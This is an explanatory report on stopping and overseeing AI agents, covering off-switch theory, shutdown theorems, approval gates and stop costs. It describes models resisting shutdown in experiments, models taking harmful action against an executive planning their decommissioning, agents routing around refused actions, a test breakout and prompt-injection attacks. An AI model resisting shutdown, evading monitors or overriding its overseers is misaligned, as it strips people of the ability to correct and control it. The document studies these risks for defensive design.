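| +10 for certain | −10q | 0% | Acts without asking |

A robot that is certain about what would benefit a person gains nothing from human oversight, even if the overseer never makes mistakes. Any chance that the overseer will make a mistake gives the robot a reason to bypass the off switch. It would do this to benefit the person, but it could harm them if its certainty is misplaced.

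Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions closely follow the real value of the action. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, as if struck by lightning. Their example of a case where deferring makes no sense is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, since the car should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

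Several later papers restate *The Off-Switch Game*. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the robot's uncertainty about the person as part of the game. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person sometimes errs, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The 43 percent threshold in the table shows that uncertainty alone is not sufficient.

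Ordinary training data may weaken the incentive further. Developers often train language models on human preferences by showing people two answers and making them choose one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that people sometimes can't rank the two, perhaps because one is kinder and the other more accurate. If forced to choose, they may pick differently on different days. The system treats this inconsistency as error, which gives it less reason to defer to them. Allowing people to answer "I can't compare these" removes this problem in the paper's model.

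A robot that greatly underrates its own information does less useful work, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. The game also has only one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of further information. If the robot could learn about U another way, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate and decide for itself. Above all, the result covers only robots that aim at the person's benefit. An agent with a fixed goal of its own is in the same position as a robot that is certain about U.

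### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley drops the assumption that the agent is trying to help and asks what follows from a few general conditions on its preferences. If the agent leaves the shutdown button alone, it expects someone to press the button with probability g. It can also try to prevent the press, lowering the probability to f, or try to cause it, raising the probability to h.

According to his first theorem, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers one outcome over the other will try to cause or prevent the pressing of the button, whichever leads to the outcome it prefers. The main conditions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, favours better chances of better outcomes, and doesn't care about tampering in itself. Such an agent tampers because doing so makes its preferred outcome more likely.

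An agent could escape this result if it had no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that this is difficult for a useful agent. Consider an agent that discovers facts. Its run may be short or long, and in either case it finds between zero and five facts. Between runs of the same length, it always prefers the one with more facts. If it has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must prefer a short run with four facts to that long run. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run. There are 36 pairs of a short and a long run, and at most six can be ties, so the agent has a preference in at least 30.

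The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to prevent its shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, as a reasonably patient researcher would. Suppose also that it is indifferent between shutting down tomorrow and spending tomorrow finding nothing before shutting down. It will then give up today's 50 facts if doing so prevents tomorrow's shutdown and lets it find 101 facts tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more, so a designer can't rely on the losses from tampering to deter them.

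Thornley argues that an agent trained to dislike tampering could develop an aversion that is too narrow, covering only the kinds of interference its designers thought of, or too weak to hold when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity. Nobody can currently inspect a system well enough to rule out either problem.

Thorstad's main objection is that the theorems describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. His analogy is a dog that would rather eat the disgusting thing in its mouth but drops it when told to. A request to stop can change an agent's choice in the same way. It gives the agent evidence that continuing would do harm, and if the agent cares about respecting people's wishes, ignoring a request is worse than carrying on without one. Thorstad is concerned with requests made to avert a catastrophe, where the evidence of harm would be especially strong.

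This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as predictions about every agent. But it brings back the assumptions of the off-switch game, since the agent must either care about the request itself or regard the person as a good judge. Whether an agent does so in a new situation depends on how well its training generalises. Thorstad discusses a result by Krakovna and Kramár, who assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function compatible with its behaviour in training. If a new situation offers many ways to continue and one way to shut down, most of those functions favour continuing. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He is probably right that models learn general ideas, but this doesn't show that they have learned to heed a request to stop reliably enough for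 an operator to depend on it.

Another way to remove an agent's reason to avoid being stopped is to give it no preference between runs of different lengths. Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained small agents in this way to collect coins on a grid. The agents did nearly as well as possible for each run length and were about equally likely to end up with each length. Thorstad objects that such agents often pass up large gains. If a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, the trained agent presses it only about half the time, even if the extra steps would let it collect a hundred times as many coins.

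### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues look for preferences that make an agent obey a stop without making it useless. The simplest idea is to add a bonus for obeying, but any finite bonus fails if the agent has enough work left to do. Suppose the bonus is 100 points and ignoring the stop would gain the agent up to 30 points per task. The agent obeys with three tasks left, because it could gain only 90 points by continuing, but it ignores the stop with four left, because it could gain 120.

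An infinite bonus for compliance creates a different problem, because the agent could no longer tell which of two permitted actions was better. Good work plus infinity is no larger than bad work plus infinity. Benavoli and colleagues instead rank actions the way a dictionary orders words. The agent first checks whether each action complies with the command, and compares their value for the task only if both comply or neither does, so no amount of work can outweigh a stop command. Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean, because one consideration is infinitely more important than another. The agent must also prefer to stay on when nobody has told it to stop, or it would have a reason to shut itself down.

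The main objection is that nobody has shown how to put such a ranking into a trained system. Benavoli and colleagues leave this to future work, and show that an agent learning the ranking from examples of people's choices could easily get it wrong. They prefer to build the priority in and have the agent learn only the value of the tasks. They also leave out time, so their result doesn't rule out an agent that acts in advance to avoid receiving a command.

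Absolute priorities also produce strange results under uncertainty. Every car journey carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive at all. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a stop command largely avoids this difficulty because its meaning is clear and its effects are predictable. But they add that something outside the agent has to bring about a safe state, as a pilot does when an airliner's autopilot switches off. Even an agent that obeyed perfectly would therefore need external arrangements to make stopping safe.

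### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down. The system would do useful work as a secondary goal for as long as it couldn't achieve the first. He credits Goldstein and Robinson, among others, with related ideas.

The system would run inside two layers of containment, with a shutdown button between them. Designers would make the inner layer just weak enough that any system with a worrying ability could get through it, and the outer layer as strong as they could. A weak system can't reach the button, so it does its work, while a dangerously capable one reaches the button and shuts itself down.

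Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this scheme would never create a dangerous system, but the proof needs four strong assumptions. For every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set must be enough to reach the button. Developers must test a system at that weaker level before building a dangerous one. The system must press the button immediately. Developers must then stop building stronger systems.

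The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because a company whose product keeps shutting itself down has an obvious reason to strengthen the inner layer and try again. If it does so often enough, the system no longer shuts itself down when it should. A system might also reach the button only after years of service, when people had come to depend on it. Or it might look for a destructive way to shut down, or spend its time searching for the button instead of working. Conitzer thinks designers could avoid most of the wasted effort by making clear to the system, after a short attempt, that further searching wasn't worthwhile. He presents the scheme as an addition to other safeguards, which seems right, since it doesn't help an operator stop an ordinary agent that is about to delete the wrong database.

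### What shutdown experiments have found

In the best-known experiment, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Perez, they ran more than 100,000 trials, and some models resisted up to 97 percent of the time. Thorstad gives a range of 88 to 95 percent for the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4). The figures may differ because the researchers tried several versions of the instructions.

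How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the wording of those instructions. When the user's message told the models to allow a shutdown, Thorstad reports, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2 percent. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers can put standing instructions, even though the system prompt is supposed to outrank the user's messages.

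Thorstad doubts that these results reveal much about dangerous situations. The task was harmless, the researchers had told the models to complete it, and most of the resistance that persisted after clearer instructions came from one model. He also cites a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind, in which resistance disappeared in three leading models when the researchers explained exactly how to comply, and also when they gave a reason for the shutdown. Much of the original behaviour may therefore have come from conflicting instructions. This is only partly reassuring for operators, because people stopping a system in a hurry don't always give clear instructions or reasons.

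Agents take risky actions much less often in less contrived settings. *The Shadow Self* (2026) tested 21 agents in benign scenarios, without the pressure built into other experiments. In scenarios about resisting shutdown, agents took a risky action 15.8 percent of the time and at least considered one 17.3 percent of the time. Across all the motives tested, they took a risky action 20.9 percent of the time on average. Anthropic, by contrast, placed leading models in a simulated company that planned to decommission them. Perez reports that five of them took a harmful action against the executive responsible in 79 to 96 percent of runs.

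The figures of 15.8 and 97 percent can both be right, because the experiments used different models, tasks and definitions of resistance. They show that models can resist a shutdown and that the rate depends heavily on the situation. None of the experiments sampled real work, so an operator can't apply their rates to an agent managing a company's servers. The models with the highest rates in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment also date from 2025, so those rates don't measure the behaviour of the models available in late 2026.

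Newer tests can cover more situations. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) turns records of agents' work into shutdown tests, using six kinds of interruption. It measures only whether an agent complies once a request arrives, so an agent that talked its operator out of making the request would get a perfect score. The tests also cover only goals that the agent receives as part of its task, and an agent that had picked up an unwanted goal in training might resist more.

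Perez notes that models often suspect they are being tested, which makes any measured rate of resistance hard to interpret. Suppose a model resists in 2 percent of test runs, suspects a test in 90 percent of them, and never resists when it suspects one. All the resistance then comes from the other 10 percent of runs, where the rate is 20 percent. If the model were never suspicious in ordinary use, 20 percent would be the better estimate. Tests can also overstate resistance, because a model that recognises an artificial story may play along with it. Researchers can separate the runs in which a model mentions its suspicion, but it may suspect a test without mentioning it.

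### Placing the stop outside the agent

An operator can decide where to put the stop without knowing how often agents resist. In Thornley's model, an agent tampers because doing so changes the probability that someone presses the button. If that probability is the same whether the agent tries to prevent the press, tries to cause it or leaves the button alone, the agent's preference about shutdown gives it no reason to tamper. An operator can meet this condition by putting the stop where the agent has no access, such as a server-side control that cancels the agent's credentials.

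But the probabilities in the model are the agent's own estimates. An agent that wrongly believes it can affect the stop may still try, and could do damage in the attempt. Operators also misjudge what an agent can reach, as OpenAI did before its agents broke out of a test in July 2026. Operators should therefore test whether the stop works against an agent that is trying to avoid it, as well as one that cooperates.

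An external stop still depends on someone deciding to use it. If the operator learns what an agent is doing mainly from the agent's reports, the agent can influence that decision without tampering with the switch. Logs that the agent can't edit are better evidence, and an automatic monitor can check them for problems. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor caught about 95 percent of violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened. If each step takes two seconds, that is about seven seconds of warning. A person would struggle to read the alert and decide whether to stop the agent in that time, but software could block the agent's next request.

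Training agents to accept a stop is still worthwhile, because a cooperative agent can leave its work in better order than a sudden cut-off would. An operator could allow ten seconds for a controlled stop, then cancel the agent's credentials whether or not it has replied. The operator should cancel any credentials that permit irreversible actions before the ten seconds begin, since an agent that was avoiding the stop could use them during that time.

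## Rejectability: refusing an action before it happens

An operator who cancels a credential before an agent can use it refuses every action that needs that credential. Most refusals are narrower. Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and the finance manager lets it pay any invoice under $5,000. She gives this general permission once, and it covers payments she will never see. If the agent asks her to confirm a $4,800 payment to an unfamiliar account and she says no, she rejects that one payment before it happens. If she halts the agent halfway through a batch of 300 payments, she interrupts the batch. She can only interrupt an action that takes time, so she can't interrupt a single payment that the bank executes as soon as it receives the request.

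Software often checks a general permission at the point where someone could reject the specific action. At PocketOS, Railway's servers checked the token, but nobody decided whether to delete that volume.

For some actions, refusal is the only option. An email that discloses a customer list to a stranger, for example, is sent too quickly for anyone to halt it, and nobody can undo the disclosure or make up for it. Refusal can also be the only option for a slow action, if the slow part happens on another company's servers and that company offers no way to cancel it.

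Refusing one request may not prevent the outcome. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, one interviewee said that after they refused several requests, the agent continued with another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary. A refusal reliably prevents an outcome only if it blocks every way the agent could bring that outcome about.

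### Default-execute and default-block

A default-execute system carries out an action unless someone stops it, while a default-block system waits until someone approves it. Liu (2026) argues in *LERA* that modern automated systems are default-execute even when people take part in them. Staff under time pressure can skip an approval or record it afterwards, and an emergency stop works only once the action has begun.

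Liu proposes a design with two parts. The first judges whether the system should act at all. The second is a gate that every route to execution must pass through, and it opens only on a verified signal from the first. Liu compares the gate to a circuit breaker, since no current flows until someone closes it. The design slows the system, which Liu accepts in order to keep people responsible for irreversible actions.

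Liu argues from definitions, and did not build the gate, measure the delay or test whether an agent could get around it. Liu also leaves open who should make the judgment, and treats its quality as a separate problem. But if the person at the gate approves everything, a default-block system takes much the same actions as a default-execute one, after a delay.

Waiting for approval can be less safe than acting. A car's automatic emergency brake would be useless if it needed the driver's approval, so designers have to choose the default for each kind of action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, falls back to blocking actions by default. If a session is set to start with an automated reviewer but the reviewer is unavailable, the session starts in manual mode, which asks the user for approval.

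### When the commit takes no time

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give a mathematical reason to put the refusal before the commit. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, though the paper gives only their own views. They consider a catastrophic action that takes no time and that nobody can reverse, such as sending a wire transfer. They assume that such actions occur at random, at an average rate Λ that depends only on what the agent is able to do. The number of catastrophes in a period T then follows a Poisson distribution with mean ΛT. The probability of none is e^(−ΛT), so

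P(at least one catastrophe) = 1 − e^(−ΛT)

If Λ is 0.01 a year and T is ten years, ΛT is 0.1 and the probability is about 9.5 percent. Monitoring does not appear in the formula, so adding monitors or making them faster doesn't change the probability. Restricting what the agent can do lowers the probability. Halving Λ brings it down to 4.9 percent, and removing the ability brings it to zero. Nagaraj and Lee think this explains why trading firms enforce a limit on order size before an order reaches the exchange. A monitor that spots an oversized trade after it has gone through is too late to stop it.

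The result follows almost immediately from its assumptions, so its value depends on how realistic they are. The first assumption is that the action takes no time. If there is an interval between when the action starts and when it becomes irrevocable, someone may be able to stop it. Nagaraj and Lee point out that designers can create such an interval with a settlement delay, a confirmation step or a staged commit. They count these measures as prevention because they change what the agent can do. The result is therefore not an argument against approval gates that hold the action before it takes effect.

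The second assumption, that monitoring cannot change the rate, is harder to accept. An agent may show signs of trouble well before it does anything irreversible. If a monitor detects an agent collecting passwords and the operator halts it, the agent can't go on to wire money. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the danger can be greater while an agent is misbehaving, but the operator cannot end the misbehaviour. If halting the agent early prevented 60 percent of catastrophes, the rate would fall to 0.004 a year and the ten-year probability to 3.9 percent. The original result holds only for catastrophes that come without usable warning.

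The simple formula also holds only if Λ stays constant, which is unlikely over ten years of new models and tools. If Λ varies, its lowest value gives a lower bound on the probability. The 0.01 is illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee call estimating such rates from real deployments the central open problem.

### Approval gates and staged commits

Requiring approval for every action wastes most requests on harmless ones. Waghmare and Sufi therefore suggest a different rule for each of their five reversibility classes. An agent may take actions that have no effect without asking, and may take restorable ones if it notifies someone afterwards. It must ask before a compensable action unless the action fits within a pre-approved budget, and must always ask before one that is hard to recover from. It may never take an irreversible action without explicit authorisation.

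Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar principle. In this mode, the agent can read files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because developers can review those changes through version control. Most other actions, including terminal commands and web requests, go to a second language model that decides whether to block them. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation can't influence it.

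When preparing an action is separate from committing it, a gate can hold a specific action for review. The agent can draft an email or fill in a payment order, but only a person or another program can send it. The approval must apply to exactly what the reviewer saw. If the agent can change the recipient afterwards, the bank may make a payment the reviewer never approved. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend taking the details from a trusted record of the tool call instead of the agent's description, and checking again if anything changes after the review.

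### Delay windows and two-person rules

A delay window holds an action for a fixed time before it takes effect, so that someone can cancel it. Britain's Faster Payments system usually moves money between banks within seconds, but since October 2024 British law has allowed the sending bank to hold a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and needs time to investigate. Suppose a false invoice leads a customer's agent to order a payment of £8,000 at ten in the morning. If the payment went through immediately, the fraudster could have moved the money on by five past ten. A hold gives the bank time to phone the customer that afternoon, and the customer can then refuse the payment.

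The hold covers only payments that look suspicious, so fraudulent ones that look ordinary still go through in seconds. Delaying every payment would give customers time to catch those too, but it would also hold up wages and house purchases.

An action with a delay window can still execute by default if nobody rejects it. Railway's 48-hour delay therefore protects only customers who learn of the deletion in time. A company that closed for a three-day weekend could lose its database even though the delay worked as designed.

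A two-person rule requires two people to authorise an action, so that one person's error or dishonesty isn't enough to cause harm. Banks commonly have one employee enter a large payment and another release it. This works only if the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the payment, and all three had misunderstood the same settings in the payment software.

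### How often a gate would ask

Waghmare and Sufi estimated the burden of approval by replaying 2,158 recorded runs from two public tests of agents, all using the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They marked each point at which a given rule would have required approval. In 949 of the runs, the test included malicious instructions planted for the agent to encounter. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and they could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

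A simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have held 18 of the 29 actions. Waghmare and Sufi's session-aware gate, which also considers what the agent has already done, would have held all 29. Once the agent has read any data, this gate treats every call that could send information out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. A web address can carry data, so the gate counted web page requests as possible leaks, and all 11 additional holds depended on this. When they treated such requests as ordinary reading, the gate held only 18.

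In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the session-aware gate would have triggered 1,904 approval requests and the simpler rule 1,895, so the extra catches came with almost no additional requests. Both rules would still have interrupted often, averaging about 1.6 requests per run. Of the 770 attack-free runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request under the session-aware gate. A third rule, which required approval only for the most severe actions, would have triggered 1,087 requests but held only nine of the 29 attack actions.

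This replay measures how often a gate would have required approval. It doesn't measure how many attacks the gate would have stopped, because that depends on which requests people would have refused, and nobody approved or refused anything in the replay.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

People who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39 percent of the whole plans it presents for approval. The high approval rate for permission requests doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of these requests are harmless.

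In an experiment, Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

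Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no projects at risk, so they may have read less carefully than someone guarding a company database. The automated check also did somewhat worse on real cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in employees' sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense if such reviews are rare enough for people to do them carefully.

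Applying these refusal rates to Nagaraj and Lee's example shows how much a gate could help. Suppose an agent proposes a catastrophic action at a rate of 0.01 a year and the reviewer refuses a share r of those proposals. The rate of catastrophe is then 0.01 × (1 − r). A reviewer who refuses 13.6 percent lowers the probability of a catastrophe within ten years from 9.5 to 8.3 percent, while one who refuses 89 percent lowers it to 1.1 percent. Two independent reviewers who each caught 13.6 percent would together catch only about 25 percent, and fewer if they tended to overlook the same things. Rates for coding commands may not carry over to catastrophes, but a gate that rarely refuses gives little protection.

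Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid, is a related problem. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues. People with an automated aid missed 41 percent of the problems it failed to flag, while people without the aid missed 3 percent of the same problems. An automated check that runs before human review could have the same effect if the reviewer assumes it has already blocked anything dangerous.

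Reviewers' behavior also changes over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between each person's earliest and latest reviews. The proposed changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and better code from the agents could justify both more approval and fewer comments.

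Many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about 48 percent of those using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let nearly any command run without approval, according to Anthropic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't show what would happen to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

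Experienced users seem to replace refusal with interruption. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a 2026 Anthropic study in which they approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. A summary of the study on jc-aiwiki says that, with experience, automatic approval rose from about 20 to over 40 percent of sessions, and interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 percent. Relying on interruption is sensible for an hour of editing, but not for an irreversible action that takes a second, because it could finish before the user interrupts.

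### Better questions and standing rules

Reviewers make better decisions when a request describes the action's consequences. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

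They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and gave different groups different amounts of information.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
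| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. Even with the best version, reviewers let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real reviewers see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, which probably makes it harder to stay alert. The extra time per request is modest. At 33 seconds each, 1.6 requests take less than a minute of a reviewer's attention, though the agent may wait much longer if the reviewer is away.

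Standing rules can reduce the number of requests, but they may also let more overreach through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assistant's task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach. Those who first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action blocked about 20 percentage points less.

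In the standing-rules group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. The rules allowed only 15 of these without asking, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Setting the rules may have made participants less wary, but Yan's study can't establish this, partly because Yan added people to the group after the initial random assignment. Overreach was not always harmful. For example, most people in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

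In Yan's study, participants who decided on every action refused a much larger share of the unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. Among many other differences between the studies, Yan's participants saw only 18 plain-language requests, more than a third of which were overreach. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to how people supervise coding agents.

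### Green's critique of human oversight

Green (2021) raises a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect of them, so requiring it creates a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm. He also told the Financial Times that overseers work on a tight schedule and "have many cases to review" (quoted in Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

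*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys a plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late for a refund. The company that deployed the agent could have required approval, the airline could have insisted on a person's consent, and the user could have denied the agent the power to make purchases, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues conclude that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. An approval button can obscure responsibility further if it shifts the blame to a user who had no realistic chance of spotting the mistake.

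Hossain and colleagues' results are a partial answer to Green, since reviewers with better information approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests. Automated reviewers are another partial answer because they don't tire. But they also make mistakes, and someone still has to be accountable for those.

Green would keep human oversight, but he proposes that before adopting an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit that case to public review. A company can gather similar evidence about its own approval gates by occasionally inserting harmless imitations of dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, and counting how many its reviewers refuse. If they refuse few, the company should ask them about fewer actions and put hard limits, such as a maximum payment, on the rest.

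## Stop cost: what is lost by stopping

A company that halts an agent loses something even when halting it was the right decision. "Stop cost" has no settled standard definition. Here it means everything lost by stopping at a given moment, and it has four parts:

C = W + (s × t) + H + R

W is the work that stopping wastes. The lost service is worth s × t, where s is its value per hour and t is the number of hours the system is down. H is any harm the halt itself causes, such as an injury when a machine stops abruptly. R is the cost of restarting, including cleaning up half-finished actions and checking that the system is fit to run.

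Suppose a wholesaler takes orders only during the day, and an agent is moving its customer accounts to a new database. Stopping the agent would waste $3,000 of work, cost $1,000 to clean up and restart, and take the ordering system offline for six hours. The stop cost is $4,000 at midnight, when nobody is ordering, but $40,000 at ten in the morning, when the wholesaler loses $6,000 for each hour offline.

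The stop cost includes only the losses that stopping adds. If an ordering system was about to fail anyway, the orders it would have lost in that failure do not count.

### Changing an agent's instructions without starting over

Zhai and colleagues define a narrower quantity, the adaptation cost, for an agent whose user changes the instructions partway through a task. It is the cost of compensating for steps that conflict with the new instructions (part of R) plus the work the agent abandons (all of W). The formula leaves out lost service and harm from the halt. That omission makes sense for an agent that keeps working, but it would understate the cost of shutting down a live service.

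One proposed method is designed to keep the adaptation cost low. When new instructions arrive, the software looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with them. It keeps everything before that step, undoes or compensates for the rest where it can, and has the agent replan from there. In one run, an agent had taken nine steps towards an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. The method kept eight steps and compensated for one. An agent that started over discarded all nine and ran out of steps before finishing.

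Zhai and colleagues tested this on StreamBench, a set of three planning tasks with simulated tools. They made 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, 144 for each method, and had another language model score the results from 1 to 5. The main methods compared as follows:

| What the agent did with the new instructions | Quality | Steps wasted | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had them from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
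| Went back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undid everything and restarted | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Carried on with them added | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignored them | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Restarting wasted 14.6 times as many steps as going back to the first conflict, and the difference in quality was small enough to be due to chance. But going back used about 17 percent more tokens, so restarting might have been cheaper for a company that pays by the token. Restarting also scored higher when the user cancelled a requirement, 3.46 against 2.94.

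How many steps are saved probably depends on how soon the user objects. In the barbecue run, the correction came immediately after the step it conflicted with, which was probably typical, since the average waste was less than one step. If the user had objected ten steps later, the method would have had to discard those ten steps too.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that continuing leads to harm, L the loss if it does, and e the chance that a stop would prevent it. An operator who continues can expect to lose p × L. An operator who stops pays C for certain, and still suffers the harm if the stop fails, so the expected loss is C + p × (1 − e) × L. Stopping is better when

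p × L × e > C

or, put another way, when p is greater than C / (e × L).

Suppose the wholesaler would lose $200,000 if the agent were corrupting its customer accounts, and halting the agent would have an 80 percent chance of preventing the loss. At midnight, the wholesaler should stop the agent if the probability of corruption is above 4,000 / (0.8 × 200,000), or 2.5 percent. At ten in the morning, the threshold is 25 percent.

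A higher threshold means waiting for stronger evidence. If one migration in a hundred corrupts data, and an alarm sounds in 90 percent of bad migrations and 10 percent of good ones, the probability of corruption after one alarm is about 8 percent. That justifies a stop at midnight but not in the morning. A second, independent and equally reliable alarm raises the probability to 45 percent, which justifies a stop at either time.

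Waiting for a second alarm can use up the time in which stopping would have helped. If the chance of preventing the loss has fallen from 80 to 40 percent by the time the second alarm sounds, the morning threshold has risen to 50 percent, and 45 percent is no longer enough to justify stopping. The wholesaler would then never have stopped the agent, despite following the rule correctly at both alarms.

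The threshold also changes if the decision-maker doesn't bear the whole loss. If three quarters of the $200,000 would fall on the wholesaler's customers and the wholesaler counted only its own share, its midnight threshold would rise from 2.5 percent to 10 percent. A regulator or a contract can correct this by making the wholesaler pay for the rest.

### Rejected takeoffs

Airlines apply much the same reasoning to takeoffs. Van Es (2010) writes in *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* that some operators and manufacturers tell pilots to stop for any observed failure at low speed, typically up to 80 or 100 knots. Between that speed and V1, pilots should stop only for an engine failure or a problem that affects safe handling. After V1, they should stop only if the aircraft is unsafe to fly.

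Most modern aircraft suppress many system warnings from about 80 knots until they have climbed to about 1,500 feet. A minor fault that would justify a stop at 40 knots doesn't justify one at 140, so designers keep the warning from distracting the pilots. According to *Rejected Takeoff*, a page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, Airbus advises crews to continue the takeoff if a single tire fails when the aircraft is no more than 20 knots below V1 and there is no sign of other damage. A burst tire weakens the braking, and a hard stop can heat the brakes enough to burst other tires.

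Pilots reject roughly one takeoff in 1,800, mostly at low speed. According to the FAA, only about 2 percent of these rejections begin above 120 knots, but they account for most of the runway overrun accidents.

Van Es examined 135 accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which the crew began to stop after V1. In 90 percent of them, the aircraft could not stop on the runway. Like the FAA's list of overruns, the sample leaves out late stops that ended well, so the 90 percent is not a failure rate for late stops. His more telling finding is that the crew should have continued in 51 percent of the cases up to 1993 and 44 percent of those afterwards.

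He made these judgments in hindsight, and most of the pilots believed at the time that they were right. In March 1993, the captain of a Boeing 747 at Frankfurt saw two buzzards over the runway, then heard a loud bang. He thought both engines on the left wing were damaged and rejected the takeoff at 177 knots, above V1. Only one engine had taken in a bird. The aircraft could not stop in the remaining distance, so he steered it off the runway onto soft ground. If both engines had been damaged, stopping might have been the better choice.

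### Stops that did harm

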